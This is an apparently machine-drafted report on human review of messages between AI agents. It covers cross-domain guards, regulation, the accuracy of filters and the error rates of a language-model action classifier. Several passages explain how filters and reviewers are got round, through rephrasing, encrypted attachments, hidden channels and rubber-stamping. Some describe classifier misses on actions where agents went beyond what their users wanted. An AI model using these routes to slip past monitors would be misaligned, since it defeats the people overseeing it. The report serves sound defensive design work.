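# Human release review of messages between AI agents: capacity, fatigue and bypass

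## What release review is and what would make it a rubber stamp

Release review is a security procedure in which a person reads a message before it leaves one network or organisation for another, and either releases it or holds it. Military and intelligence networks have used it since the 1970s, and security designers now propose it for messages between AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that answers questions and also takes actions on a user's behalf, such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web and calling other companies' software. An agent-to-agent message is any content that one agent sends to another, such as a request or a result.

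Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent inside its own network, with access to stock levels, contracts and internal email. The agent drafts a summary for a pump supplier's ordering agent, requesting 4,000 pumps and giving a delivery address and date. The last sentence says that the assembly line stops on 14 March if the pumps are late. A purchasing clerk sees the draft on her screen and can either release or hold it. Most of the draft has to go out for the order to be placed, but the last sentence reveals to the supplier that the manufacturer cannot risk walking away over the price. That sentence contains no password, no customer's name and nothing marked confidential. Whether the clerk stops it depends on whether she knows about the price talks, how many drafts she has already read that day, and what happens to her if the order goes out late.

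### Security domains and the hard direction

The two companies' networks are separate security domains. A security domain is a network or system whose users and data fall under one security policy, and a guard is a device between two domains that passes only messages that meet set rules. Government documents also use the term cross-domain solution. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) guide *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) calls the more sensitive or trusted domain the high side and the other the low side. These terms were developed for classified networks but also apply to ordinary companies. For example, New Zealand's signals agency, GCSB (2025), counts a traditional internet gateway as one form of transfer gateway between domains. Which side is high depends on the information in question. The manufacturer's network is the high side for the production schedule, while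 the supplier's network is the high side for the supplier's cost prices.

The data-transfer guidelines from ASD (2026) treat imports and exports differently. When staff manually import data, they scan it for malicious content, and a person needs to look only at what fails the scan. Before data is exported from SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, a trustworthy person, such as the chief information security officer, should review and authorise it.

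The asymmetry makes sense because a scanner can look for malicious code in a file, but has little to go on when judging whether a sentence may leave. That depends on what the sentence means, who will read it and what that reader already knows. A release also can't be undone, since nobody can make the supplier forget the date. And a malicious sender can hide data inside innocent content (steganography). ASD describes the number of ways to do this as effectively unlimited, and concludes that a guard handling complex data can narrow such hidden channels but is unlikely to close them. A human reviewer is no better placed than the guard to notice a code in the spacing between words. Reviewers therefore receive the messages that must be judged on meaning, along with some whose hidden data no reader could detect.

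Imports can also cause leaks. ASD's list of threats includes software that enters from the low side to send data back out.

### Four places to put the person

Organisations can arrange human review in four ways, which differ in what the person reads and when.

In the simplest form of release review, a clerk reads every message before an agent can send it. This avoids relying on software to choose which messages she sees, but she has to read all the traffic.

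In review of flagged messages, a software filter examines every message and sends the clerk only those that look suspicious. The simplest version is a dirty-word filter, which flags any message containing a term from a list of sensitive words. Every filter makes two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags, and its miss rate is the share of bad messages it lets through. Most word lists would miss the sentence about the assembly line, so she would never see it.

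Under advance approval, a person reads a description of a whole flow or plan and approves it once. The clerk's manager might allow the agent to send this supplier part numbers, quantities and dates for the next ninety days. The agent then sends the individual messages without anyone reading them. How safe this is depends on how tightly the format restricts what a message can contain. A message with fields only for part number, quantity and date has no place for the sentence about 14 March, but a free-text comments box would give the agent somewhere to put it.

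Commercial agent products already mix these arrangements rather than relying on item-by-item approval alone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations at run time, 16 let the user set boundaries such as permitted directories or network ranges, and 14 accept written policies. Boundaries and policies mostly give permission in advance. The survey covers everything an agent does, including file edits and shell commands, so it is only indirect evidence about messages that cross between organisations.

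Finally, an auditor can read a sample of messages after they have gone. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate. An auditor who finds the sentence about the assembly line can retrain the clerk or change the filter, but the supplier has already read the sentence. In the other arrangements, the person decides while a refusal can still keep the content inside, so they are gates and after-the-fact sampling is not.

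### When a review is meaningful

Rubber stamping means approving messages with little regard for their content. A commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that human overseers of AI do this too easily, being "unable – or perhaps unwilling" to evaluate the machine's output critically. A test for meaningful review has to catch both kinds of reviewer, as well as those who are able and willing but still miss most of what matters. Three conditions together cover all of these cases.

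**The reviewer can understand what the message releases.** The clerk has to know that price talks are under way, which the draft does not mention. A message in plain English can fail this condition if only people in another department know the context that makes it harmful.

**The reviewer can refuse in practice.** A hold button is not enough if every hold delays production and the clerk's manager counts delays against her. Under the EDPS checklist, operators should be able to halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal", and each should have a maximum workload for the shift.

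**The reviewer stops a stated share of bad messages.** The detection rate, *d*, is the share of bad messages shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Under rubber stamping it is close to zero. The organisation has to set the rate it needs before measuring, and that rate depends on the boundary: 80% may be tolerable for bargaining positions but far too low for the names of informants. The organisation also needs to measure the share of harmless messages that the reviewer holds, because a reviewer who holds everything has a perfect detection rate but blocks all communication across the boundary.

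Organisations can most easily leave out the third condition, because a review that catches nothing still has uses. Under ASD's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), human users are accountable for the data transfers they perform. When an agent prepares a transfer and a clerk clicks release, the clerk is presumably accountable for it, and her approval puts her name in the log even if she did not read the draft.

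### How far the law goes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which governs human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, comes close to the first two conditions. That legal category includes systems used for recruitment and credit scoring, but probably not an agent that orders pumps. For much agent-to-agent traffic, the article is therefore a standard for comparison rather than a legal requirement.

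The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These requirements roughly cover understanding and refusal, but the article concerns understanding of the system, and a clerk could know exactly how the purchasing agent works without knowing about the price talks. Reversing an output that crosses a boundary also does little good once the recipient has read the message.

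The article has little on the third condition. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but a tired reviewer can be aware of this tendency and still give in to it. The article sets no detection rate or workload limit. It sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

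None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

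Under the *Data protection and privacy* part of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated when no human played a meaningful part in it. The UK regulator, the ICO, has drafted an interpretation in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making. Under this draft, human involvement must be active and "not just a token gesture". The person should have the training to understand the system's logic and limits, take account of the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. The involvement must also come before the decision takes effect.

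The ICO's draft applies only to decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a benefit or a loan. An insurer's agent that sends a refusal to a broker's agent might be in scope, and the pump order is not. Within that scope, though, the draft bears directly on the choice between arrangements:

- The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks as insufficient, because some decisions then receive no check. The same reasoning would seem to reach review of flagged messages, since nobody looks at what the filter passes.
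- Advance approval splits in two. Where a human sets a simple rule and software merely applies it, as when a shop decides which payment cards to accept, the ICO regards the decision as the human's. Designing a system that goes on to make its own evaluations does not count as involvement in them. A fixed order form looks like the shop's rule. A standing permission for an agent to write whatever the negotiation needs looks like the design of a system.

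The ICO's draft guidance is not yet final. The ICO has closed its consultation and plans to publish the final version in winter 2026, according to its *Technology* page of planned guidance. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the regulator was also gathering evidence specifically on AI agents until 20 November for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The themes included security and logging.

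Like Article 14, the ICO's draft contains no detection rate. The EDPS checklist comes closest to providing one. It lists the error detection rate as a possible performance indicator and recommends that organisations regularly inject simulated anomalies and record how accurately and quickly operators respond. In release review, this would be a seeded test, in which someone places a known bad message in the queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. The checklist sets no pass mark and is not presented as a test of legal compliance.

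### The question in numbers

Some invented figures show what has to be measured. Let 10,000 messages a day head for the boundary, ten of them bad. The filter has a false-positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 20%, so it flags about 200 harmless messages and eight bad ones. The review share, written *f*, is the share of all boundary-crossing messages that goes to a human, here about 2%. If the clerk's detection rate is 75%, she stops six of the eight. Four bad messages leave: two that she approved and two that she never saw. In general,

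share of bad messages stopped = (1 − miss rate) × *d*

which here is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The formula covers only messages that reach the gate. A bypass, meaning a route or standing permission that avoids release review, takes content out of the sum altogether.

The clerk's approval rate would show almost none of this. A perfect reviewer of this queue approves 96% of it, the clerk approves 97% if she holds nothing harmless, and a rubber stamp approves 100%. Seeded tests are needed because the ordinary log is not enough to distinguish these reviewers with any confidence.

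If traffic grows tenfold with the same mix, the queue rises from about 208 messages a day to 2,080. At a minute each, the clerk's work goes from three and a half hours to nearly 35. The organisation can hire more reviewers, let messages wait, or loosen the filter's settings so that fewer reach a human, which raises the miss rate. If it does none of these and she must clear the queue in an eight-hour day, she has 14 seconds for each message. The gate still stops 60 of the day's 100 bad messages if her detection rate holds at 75%, but only 20 if it falls to 25%.

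We therefore need to find how *d* changes with the number of messages each reviewer must clear in a day, and the traffic at which *d* falls below the share the organisation said it needed.

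## How a guard moves a message and where the human reviewer stands

The clerk in the pump example is one check among several. Before a draft reaches her, a guard receives it, compares it with a set of rules and may change its format. After she approves it, other software sends it on. How much she can catch depends partly on the software on either side of her. So does the value of her approval, because if the text sent differs from the text she read, she hasn't approved what was sent.

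Guards exist because the standard rule for secret computer systems would block the pump order. The Bell-LaPadula model of 1974 forbids any program from writing data to a place with a lower security level than its own. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, the rule is mainly meant to protect against users being tricked. Someone with a Top Secret clearance, for example, may open a document containing a hidden program, which then runs with her permissions and copies her files to where its author can read them. A ban on all downward writing defeats the hidden program, but it also blocks every legitimate message from the high side to the low side. A guard is a deliberate exception to the ban, with permission to write downwards subject to checks.

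### One message through the guard

Suppose the manufacturer puts a guard between its own network and the supplier's. Designs differ in order and detail, but the functions that ASD lists for a cross-domain solution would take the draft order through roughly these steps:

1. On receipt, the guard accepts the draft only from a user or system that it can authenticate. It ends the incoming network connection here and later opens a new one on the far side, so no traffic runs straight through.
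2. In the format check, it compares the draft with a schema, which is a description of the messages it expects. It may also rebuild the file from its permitted parts, which can strip out hidden content.
3. In the label check, it compares the draft's sensitivity marking with what the supplier's network may receive.
4. Content filters, such as a dirty-word filter, search the text for material that should not leave. The sentence about 14 March gets through.
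5. If the manufacturer's policy requires human review for this kind of message, the guard holds the draft until the clerk accepts or rejects it.
6. On release, the guard sends the approved draft over the new connection.
7. The audit log records the transfer and the decisions that led to it.

The default throughout is to block, so a draft stays inside if it fits no rule or arrives when a component has failed. ASD also allows approval in the system where the message starts, before the guard receives it. The clerk might then approve the draft in the manufacturer's purchasing software, and the guard would need proof that she had.

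### The officer who read everything

An early design, the ACCAT Guard, put a person at the fifth step for all outgoing traffic, so the review share *f* for those messages was 100%. According to Logicon's *FORSCOM Security Monitor (FSM) Computer Program Development Specification* (1981), a Security Watch Officer had to screen everything that went from the high side to the low side. The system carried mail and database queries over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Some queries came in plain English, and the guard's staff had to translate those by hand into a form the receiving computer could process.

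After a phase of testing, Logicon, the contractor that built the guard, added a requirement for automatic downgrading, meaning release to the low side without a person's approval. Logicon said this would reduce the officer's workload and make the system respond faster. Because the requirement comes from the people who built the system, it is good evidence that reading every message was a burden. It isn't evidence of how heavy the burden was, because it includes no figures for the workload, such as messages per hour, queue length or officers on shift.

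The new requirement was for a second guard, at the US Army's Forces Command (FORSCOM). FORSCOM wanted outlying sites with lower classifications to use its Top Secret command-and-control computer through a guard, which would save the cost of upgrading those sites to Top Secret. Its users would carry on a running dialogue with the computer from terminals, instead of exchanging separate messages as ACCAT users had. Logicon's tables of that dialogue contain at least seven prompts between connecting and the first useful command, including "IDENT?" and "SYSTEM ?". Under the ACCAT rule, an officer would have had to approve each prompt before the user could answer it.

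Logicon stored the expected dialogue in the guard as a branching tree. When the computer's output exactly matched what it should print at that point, the guard passed it without human review. Anything else, such as the text of a teleconference message, counted as "variable data" and went to a reviewer, whom Logicon called the Screener. For one kind of match, the guard discarded the output it had received and sent its own stored copy of the text. Nobody could hide a secret in the wording of such a prompt, because it never came from the high side.

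The FORSCOM guard released only what it recognised as harmless, the reverse of a dirty-word filter, which releases whatever it does not recognise as harmful. The FORSCOM method is much safer, but it works only where someone can write down every acceptable message in advance. Someone could do that for the prompts of a 1980 timesharing system, but not for a negotiation in free text.

Even harmless prompts can carry a signal if a hidden program controls how often they appear. Presumably for that reason, Logicon limited how many messages per minute the guard could release automatically to each user. The sample settings range from 1 to 25. If a user exceeded the limit, the guard sent *all* of that user's output to the Screener. This makes sense as a response to a suspicious burst, but it raises the share of that user's messages needing review to 100% just when there is most to read. ASD's current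 guidance also calls for action when traffic passes a set volume, though its examples are alerting or blocking.

The guard assigned each new user to the Screener who had the fewest users, regardless of how many messages those users generated. When no Screener was on duty, a user could keep working until some output needed review, and then had to wait or log off unless a supervisor changed the settings. One of those settings switched screening off. Logicon intended to remove security-relevant test controls from an operational version.

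It is hard to establish how well these systems worked. The trial, part of a military exercise called PROUD SPIRIT, only simulated release to a lower level, so a wrong approval would have leaked nothing. At the end of 1981, *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) classed the FORSCOM guard as a demonstration and the ACCAT Guard as too incomplete to evaluate. Its tables also include a planned guard for NASA's Space Shuttle planning that would have no operator. Within a few years, designers had gone from having a person read every message to planning a guard without a human reader, though Landwehr found no useful quantitative measure for comparing the security of such systems.

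### What the Screener saw and could do

Logicon specified the Screener's side of the FORSCOM guard almost keystroke by keystroke. When a request arrived, the terminal sounded three bells. The Screener pressed return and saw the first page of the data, with a classification such as SECRET underneath. The low-side user had typed that classification when the computer asked how to classify the output, so the Screener could not tell from it whether the content matched.

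The Screener could reject the request on any page, but the option to accept appeared only on the last one. After that, the Screener could call up two more screens showing the exchange that had led to the output. As with the pump order, whether a line was harmless could depend on that context. The Screener then had to confirm every decision with a second keystroke. The software also discarded anything typed before a prompt appeared, so a Screener could not approve a request by typing ahead.

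Reviewers could not edit messages. A clerk with the same controls could not delete the sentence about 14 March and send the rest of the order. She would have to reject the whole draft and delay the pumps, which makes every refusal more disruptive and presumably rarer.

Logicon said its trusted software guaranteed that information passed to the lower security level only if the Screener had "viewed all the information" and approved it. The software could guarantee only that every page had appeared on the screen, so a Screener could meet its requirements by paging to the end and pressing two keys without reading the text.

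The audit log could help tell these two Screeners apart. It recorded when a review began, when the Screener decided and what text was accepted or rejected, and Logicon pointed out that the two times show how long the decision took. In the specification's sample entries, a Screener begins a review at 14:19:22 and accepts the single word "DATE" as output for the same user at 14:21:18, nearly two minutes later. The entries are illustrations and may not belong to the same request, so they are no guide to normal speed. Still, a two-second decision on five pages is strong evidence of rubber stamping, though two seconds may be enough for one word. A long decision time is much weaker evidence of careful review, since the Screener may have been away from the desk.

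The guard also had to make sure that it sent exactly the text the reviewer had approved. In the FORSCOM design, the Screener's program could not send anything. The main guard program wrote the output to a file, the Screener's program displayed that file and returned an acceptance or a rejection, and the main program then released or withheld the output. This is safe only if no other program can alter the file between display and release.

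Later designers closed that gap with an assured pipeline, a chain of programs in which each can take data only from the one before it and pass data only to the one after. *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture*, by Heckman, Schell and Reed, describes one way to build it. The operating system attaches a tag to every file and program in the guard, and a program without the tag cannot modify a file that has it. Further tags keep the stages in order. A hidden program elsewhere on the machine therefore cannot swap the text after the reviewer approves it.

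### Smith's mail guard

*Constructing a High Assurance Mail Guard* (Smith, 1994) describes an assured pipeline for ordinary email between a secret network and an unclassified one. Smith's team at Secure Computing Corporation wanted to use off-the-shelf mail software but did not trust it, so they confined it. They ran one copy of the mail program on each side of the guard, and neither copy could read messages across the boundary. Messages could cross only through a set of programs that filtered them and moved approved ones to the other side's queue.

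Each site chose its own filters. An address filter checked the sender and recipients against a list. A label filter searched the message for a classification line that the author had to type. One attachment filter allowed only certain file types, and another checked for a tag showing that special software on the sender's computer had reviewed the attachment. A signature filter passed a message only if it had a valid digital signature, and could also check that the signer had authority to send mail through the guard. Sites could also choose an encryption filter. All of these filters examined marks on or around the message, and none assessed what its text revealed or passed it to a person to read.

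The checks added little to delivery time. In a revised table of results, delivery took an average of 35 seconds with no filtering, 37 with address checks and 44 with signature checks, and Smith estimated 47 for encryption. The body of the paper still gives an older average of 52 seconds for unfiltered mail, with a worst case of 113, so the exact values deserve some caution. The signature check added nine seconds to the delivery of a 10,000-byte test message. In plain English, a message of that size would be around 1,600 words, which would take a person roughly seven minutes to read once.

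"High assurance" has a narrow meaning here. Smith's team used formal analysis, which relies on mathematical models of the system's design, to show that the guard releases a message if and only if the chosen filters accept it. Smith writes that the purpose is to ensure that the tests always run, "regardless of how strong or weak the tests themselves might be". If the manufacturer relied on the label filter and someone had labelled the pump order as fit for release, the guard would send the sentence about 14 March to the supplier, and this would be consistent with the analysis. The analysis does not cover whether the guard stays available or whether the recipient needs to know what the message contains.

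Smith had reason not to attempt more. He later wrote, in Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security*, that it is "almost impossible" to separate sensitive from less sensitive material through automated access restrictions. Heckman and colleagues also observe that word searches and the removal of sensitive details often need a human check before release. Determining how far modern filters have changed this requires measuring their accuracy, because a proof that a filter always runs doesn't show how accurate it is.

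The signature filter checks for a valid signature, which shows that the holder of a particular key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. A guard needs this proof when approval happens elsewhere, and it ties the approval to the exact text. But the filter leaves the judgement about content entirely to the signer. Smith acknowledges this, writing that release decisions should rest on "the witting act of an authorized individual" and that people who write email behind the guard must make sure it meets the site's rules.

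The advantages of this arrangement are that authors usually know their subject better than a reviewer at the boundary does, and that a site with more authors has more people to check the messages. But the author wants the message to go, and nobody else checks for mistakes the author missed. The arrangement also depends on people signing deliberately. If the clerk's software signs every draft for her, the filter will pass messages that no person has judged.

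Many guards in use may not provide even the narrow guarantee. In January 2012, a US government list of cross-domain products had 28 entries, 19 of them for transferring data. Heckman and colleagues concluded, from what they call a cursory examination, that most of these transfer guards ran on ordinary operating systems that a skilled attacker could subvert from within. They work for Aesec, the company behind the alternative they propose, so they have an interest in the comparison. But their general point is sound: an attacker who controls the operating system can skip the filters or replace the text after approval, and even a careful reviewer could not detect this.

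### When current rules call for a person

The US requirement largely lets the organisation that runs the guard decide which messages a human reviews. The September 2025 version, reproduced on STIG Viewer's *The ALG that is part of a CDS must enforce the use* (2025), requires a gateway in a cross-domain solution to enforce human review for "organization-defined information flows under organization-defined conditions". According to the accompanying explanation, filters make errors in marginal cases, so where software cannot make the whole decision, an organisation may use a person instead of the filters or in addition to them. It may also require review anywhere else it thinks necessary. An organisation could presumably comply while sending very little of its traffic to a human.

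Once the organisation has called for a review, the system must show the reviewer the data in its native form, as the application that created it would display it, and wait for an answer before acting. The reviewer must not be able to skip any remaining filters, so human approval alone is never enough to release a message.

Native display helps a reviewer judge meaning, because a spreadsheet is easier to understand as a grid than as a stream of code. It helps much less with hidden data. Smith points out on Cryptosmith that a Microsoft Word file can retain text its owner tried to delete, which the normal view will not show. ASD's guide calls for nearly the opposite of native display, a manual process that "reveals any hidden content to a knowledgeable reviewer". A guard could meet both needs by offering two views of the same file, or by stripping out the hidden parts first.

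In Australia, the same guide allows a message to be released if it conforms to the security policy or if a person approves it through a secure manual process. Human approval is therefore optional in general, but ASD's separate data-transfer guidelines call for it when data leaves SECRET and TOP SECRET systems. Whoever approves a release must know the material and how sensitive it is. ASD also warns system developers that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they can get worse as the data gets longer or arrives more often. ASD gives no figures for this, and the warning doesn't cover plainly visible text such as the sentence about 14 March.

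New Zealand has the strictest wording. GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* requires "trusted sources" to authorise all data that leaves a Confidential, Secret or Top Secret domain, and requires the agency to log it all. Trusted sources are staff with delegated authority to assess and approve releases, and they must come from a strictly limited list that the accreditation authority approves. A small group must therefore review everything that leaves these domains. GCSB also forbids direct connections across large gaps in classification, such as from Secret to unclassified, so some messages must cross several boundaries and may need authorisation at more than one.

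Human review may be workable because gateways from highly classified systems generally carry only highly structured formal messages, according to GCSB, and these are quicker to check than free text. A trusted source may also be able to authorise a fixed type of message in advance, since the wording does not make clear whether they must look at each one. If each message needs its own decision, the small list of approvers limits how much traffic can leave. Neither GCSB's section on cross-domain solutions nor the US requirement sets a maximum number of messages per reviewer.

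## Word lists and content classifiers that decide what reaches the reviewer

No official cap limits a reviewer's workload, so in practice it depends on how many messages the filter sends her. Filters are now much more accurate than the early word lists, but they still flag harmless messages and let bad ones through, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

### What a word list catches

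The dirty-word filter is one of the techniques GCSB lists for finding suspicious data at a gateway. It searches the text of a message, and of any attachment it can open, for terms on a word list. If it finds one, it blocks the message or puts it in a reviewer's queue, regardless of what the sentence means.

Each word added to the list catches one way of phrasing a secret, but also flags every harmless use of that word. If the manufacturer lists "margin" because its profit margins are confidential, the filter will flag a harmless draft asking the supplier to leave a 5 mm margin around the bolt holes. The sentence about the assembly line will still go out without review. The manufacturer could add "stops" to the list, but then the clerk would also receive every draft asking whether a pump stops when the pressure falls. The agent might also avoid the word by writing that the plant "will stand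 idle" from 14 March.

A short list of distinctive terms avoids most of these false alarms. Oliver (2026), in *Secure Government Email Keyword Blocking Deployment Guide*, sets out such a list for New Zealand government agencies. At a minimum, it has seven classification markings in square brackets, such as [SECRET]. To allow for typing errors, each marking also appears in curly brackets and in two mismatched pairs of brackets, which makes 28 search terms. Since the brackets are part of the term, an email about a secret ballot should pass. But the filter finds only material that somebody has marked, so it misses a paragraph copied from a secret report into an unmarked email. Oliver calls keyword blocking a "low level form" of data loss prevention, which is software that stops sensitive data from leaving an organisation.

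The guide itself illustrates both errors. It is unclassified but contains every term on the list, so the rules it describes would stop anyone emailing it. Oliver suggests sending it as an encrypted attachment with a password. The rules can't scan encrypted files, so they record no match and let the email through, as they would if the attachment were an encrypted secret report. They also let through emails that contain only a link to a shared file, which is now the default way of "attaching" a document in Microsoft 365. The New Zealand rules reject matching emails with no human review, so a false alarm inconveniences the sender and gives them a reason to learn the workaround.

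Word lists have also lasted a long time in military guards. Brown and Charlebois (2010), in *Security classification using automated learning (SCALE)*, reviewed the main guards with US approval at the time and found that all of them supported some form of dirty-word search, along with format and label checks. Two of them, Radiant Mercury and ISSE, generally held data in an unexpected format for a human operator to review. The designers had a reason to keep content scanning this simple, since a radical change to an approved guard would mean certifying it again. Brown and Charlebois, of Canada's defence research agency, proposed running more advanced analysis in a separate module and passing the result to the guard.

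### Filters that learn from examples

Before turning to learned filters, engineers tried to write better patterns. A plain list contains only fixed terms, but a pattern can describe a combination of words or all the forms of one word. *Assentor®*, a paper on a product that monitors brokers' email for signs of insider trading and other misconduct, reports that pattern matching made significantly fewer errors of both kinds than keyword search. Monteith (2001), in *Genoa TIE, Advanced Boundary Controller Experiment*, tested syntactic and natural-language filters for a guard on traffic between parts of Project Genoa, a prototype system from the US defence research agency DARPA for helping national leaders head off crises. The experiment is better evidence that people wanted an automated guard that could handle language than of how accurate one would be in daily use.

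The clearest measurements come from *Keeping the Good Stuff In* (Yerazunis, Kato and colleagues, 2010), a Mitsubishi Electric paper on a filter for outgoing company email in Japanese. Native speakers first wrote and tuned 170 word patterns by hand. These caught 89% of the confidential emails in a test set of about 14,000, so roughly one in nine would have got out. The team had money, expertise and plenty of examples, but still concluded that keywords capture the meaning of language poorly.

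They then trained software on emails that people had already sorted into confidential and non-confidential. They used three methods:

- One compared short sequences of characters with those typical of each kind of mail.
- Another built a statistical model of each kind and checked which model predicted the new email better.
- The last looked for the boundary that separated the two kinds by the widest margin.

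None of the programmers could read Japanese. They trained the filters on nine tenths of the emails, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every email had been used for testing.

The three filters each missed between 30 and 141 of the 12,555 confidential emails. They tended to miss different ones, so the team combined them, raising an alarm whenever any of the three did. The combination missed 11 confidential emails but raised 95 false alarms on 1,690 harmless ones, compared with between 17 and 57 for the individual filters. Over three random divisions of the mail, it caught an average of 99.93% of confidential emails and flagged 5.21% of harmless ones.

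These results are very good, but they are limited evidence about release review. Yerazunis and colleagues report a precision of 99.3%, meaning that 99.3% of alarms were correct. About 85% of the test mail was confidential, so flagging everything would have given a precision of about 85%. If one message in a thousand were bad, a filter with the same error rates would be right in about 2% of its alarms. The emails also came from one company, and replies quoting earlier emails may have put nearly the same text into both the training and test sets, which would make the filter look more accurate than it is.

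The test also dealt with accidental leaks. A spy could get past the filter by encrypting a message or sending a picture of a document. The team's conclusion that the software beats human reviewers calls for even more caution, because they didn't test any reviewers and assumed that people would do about as well as human-written patterns.

A filter of this kind also can't recognise a secret that resembles nothing in its training examples. If the manufacturer has never had an assembly line at risk before, its old emails may contain nothing like the sentence about 14 March. Yerazunis and colleagues dealt with new projects by adding keywords back in beside the learned filters, which raised the false-positive rate from 5.95% to 9.41% in their test. (Those were probably not the original 170 patterns. If 4% of the original patterns' alarms were false, as the team found, the patterns would have flagged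 around 27% of the harmless mail in this set on their own.)

Training a classifier creates a risk because the organisation has to gather its most sensitive messages in one place. Someone who can submit unlimited text to the trained classifier may also be able to work out which topics it protects.

A test on government documents gave much weaker results. Brown and Charlebois trained filters on abstracts of declassified US foreign-policy documents whose original markings were known. Each of the three collections, on Afghanistan, China and the Philippines, had 176 to 262 documents, half of them originally classified. The filters were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the mistakes fell equally on both kinds of document, a filter this accurate would flag about a fifth of harmless messages and miss about a fifth of the bad ones.

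Small training sets and unreliable original markings are both likely reasons for the gap. Brown and Charlebois cite expert testimony to the US Congress that officials had overclassified an estimated half of military-related documents. Subject matter probably contributed too. The classified and unclassified documents in each collection dealt with the same country in the same years, so a filter could not succeed just by recognising the topic. A company's confidential mail may well cover different subjects from its ordinary mail, which would make it easier to filter. The pump order is closer to the government documents, because its one harmful sentence is about pump delivery, like the rest of the draft.

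When Brown and Charlebois let the software leave low-confidence documents unlabelled, it labelled the rest with over 90% accuracy. An organisation could send the unlabelled documents to a human reviewer, but this wouldn't catch bad messages that the software labels harmless with high confidence. The software was also very sensitive to changes in topic and security policy, so an organisation would have to keep retraining it.

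A message can be sensitive partly because of facts it doesn't contain, such as the price talks behind the pump order. Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues (2016) tried to give the filter some of this background in *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments*. They monitored which documents users brought into a closed working environment, then used those documents to judge whatever users created there. This improved detection of wrongly classified documents whose text had been changed in more complex ways. In 2017 the group demonstrated the approach on real classified and unclassified documents, and warned that an attacker can manipulate a naively built classifier.

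Kongsgård's thesis aimed to end the reliance on labels that users choose by hand for every file (University of Oslo, 2017). Smith's mail guard has the same weakness, which he accepted. In the pump example, a filter that records what the agent reads could connect a delivery date in the draft with a memo on the price talks that the agent had opened an hour earlier. A word list could do this only if somebody had foreseen the connection.

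### A language model as the filter

A large language model can act as a filter by following written instructions, without training examples from the organisation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives error rates for such a filter in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks its user before it runs commands or changes files. In auto mode, fixed rules allow low-risk actions such as reading files, and a language model decides whether to allow the rest in the user's place.

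The model decides whether to block an action in up to two stages. In the first, it answers with a single yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action goes ahead. If the answer is yes, the model assesses the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and the action is blocked only if the second answer is also yes.

In the Mitsubishi design, any one of three filters could raise the alarm, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. Requiring two stages to agree has the opposite effect, which Anthropic measured. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the false-positive rate fell from 8.5% after the first stage to 0.4% after both. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

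The 17% is based on only 52 cases, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The second stage let through only about five more of these cases than the first. Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to send data out, such as posting sensitive files to a website or hiding a password in a web address. These attempts were artificial but closer to what release review handles, and the miss rate on them rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

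In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history. Rewording the instructions to correct this did more harm than good. A model could make the same mistake with the pump order. The manager has told the agent to make sure the pumps arrive on time, so a model might treat explaining the deadline to the supplier as part of the job.

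Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a wrong decision, and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions. When the team put this material back, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions.

The same choice would do more harm for messages between organisations. If the price talks appear only in an email that the purchasing agent has read, a classifier without that email can't identify why the date matters. The Norwegian approach would supply the email, but it might also let the email's author influence the filter.

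### What the error rates do to a queue

These rates are for coding actions and probably won't hold exactly for messages between agents, but they give a rough idea of what ends up in a reviewer's queue. Suppose agents try to send 100,000 messages across the boundary and 100 of them are bad, the same one in a thousand as in the earlier example. The first stage alone flags 8.5% of the harmless messages, or about 8,490, and 93 of the bad ones. Both stages together flag about 400 harmless messages and 83 bad ones.

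| Filter, and the test that supplies its miss rate | Harmless messages flagged | Bad messages flagged | Bad messages no reviewer sees | Share of the queue that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, Anthropic, real overreach | 8,490 | 93 | 7 | 1.1% |
| Both stages, Anthropic, real overreach | 400 | 83 | 17 | 17% |
| First stage, Anthropic, generated data theft | 8,490 | 98 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Both stages, Anthropic, generated data theft | 400 | 94 | 6 | 19% |
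| Three learned filters, Yerazunis and colleagues | 5,200 | almost 100 | fewer than 1 | 1.9% |

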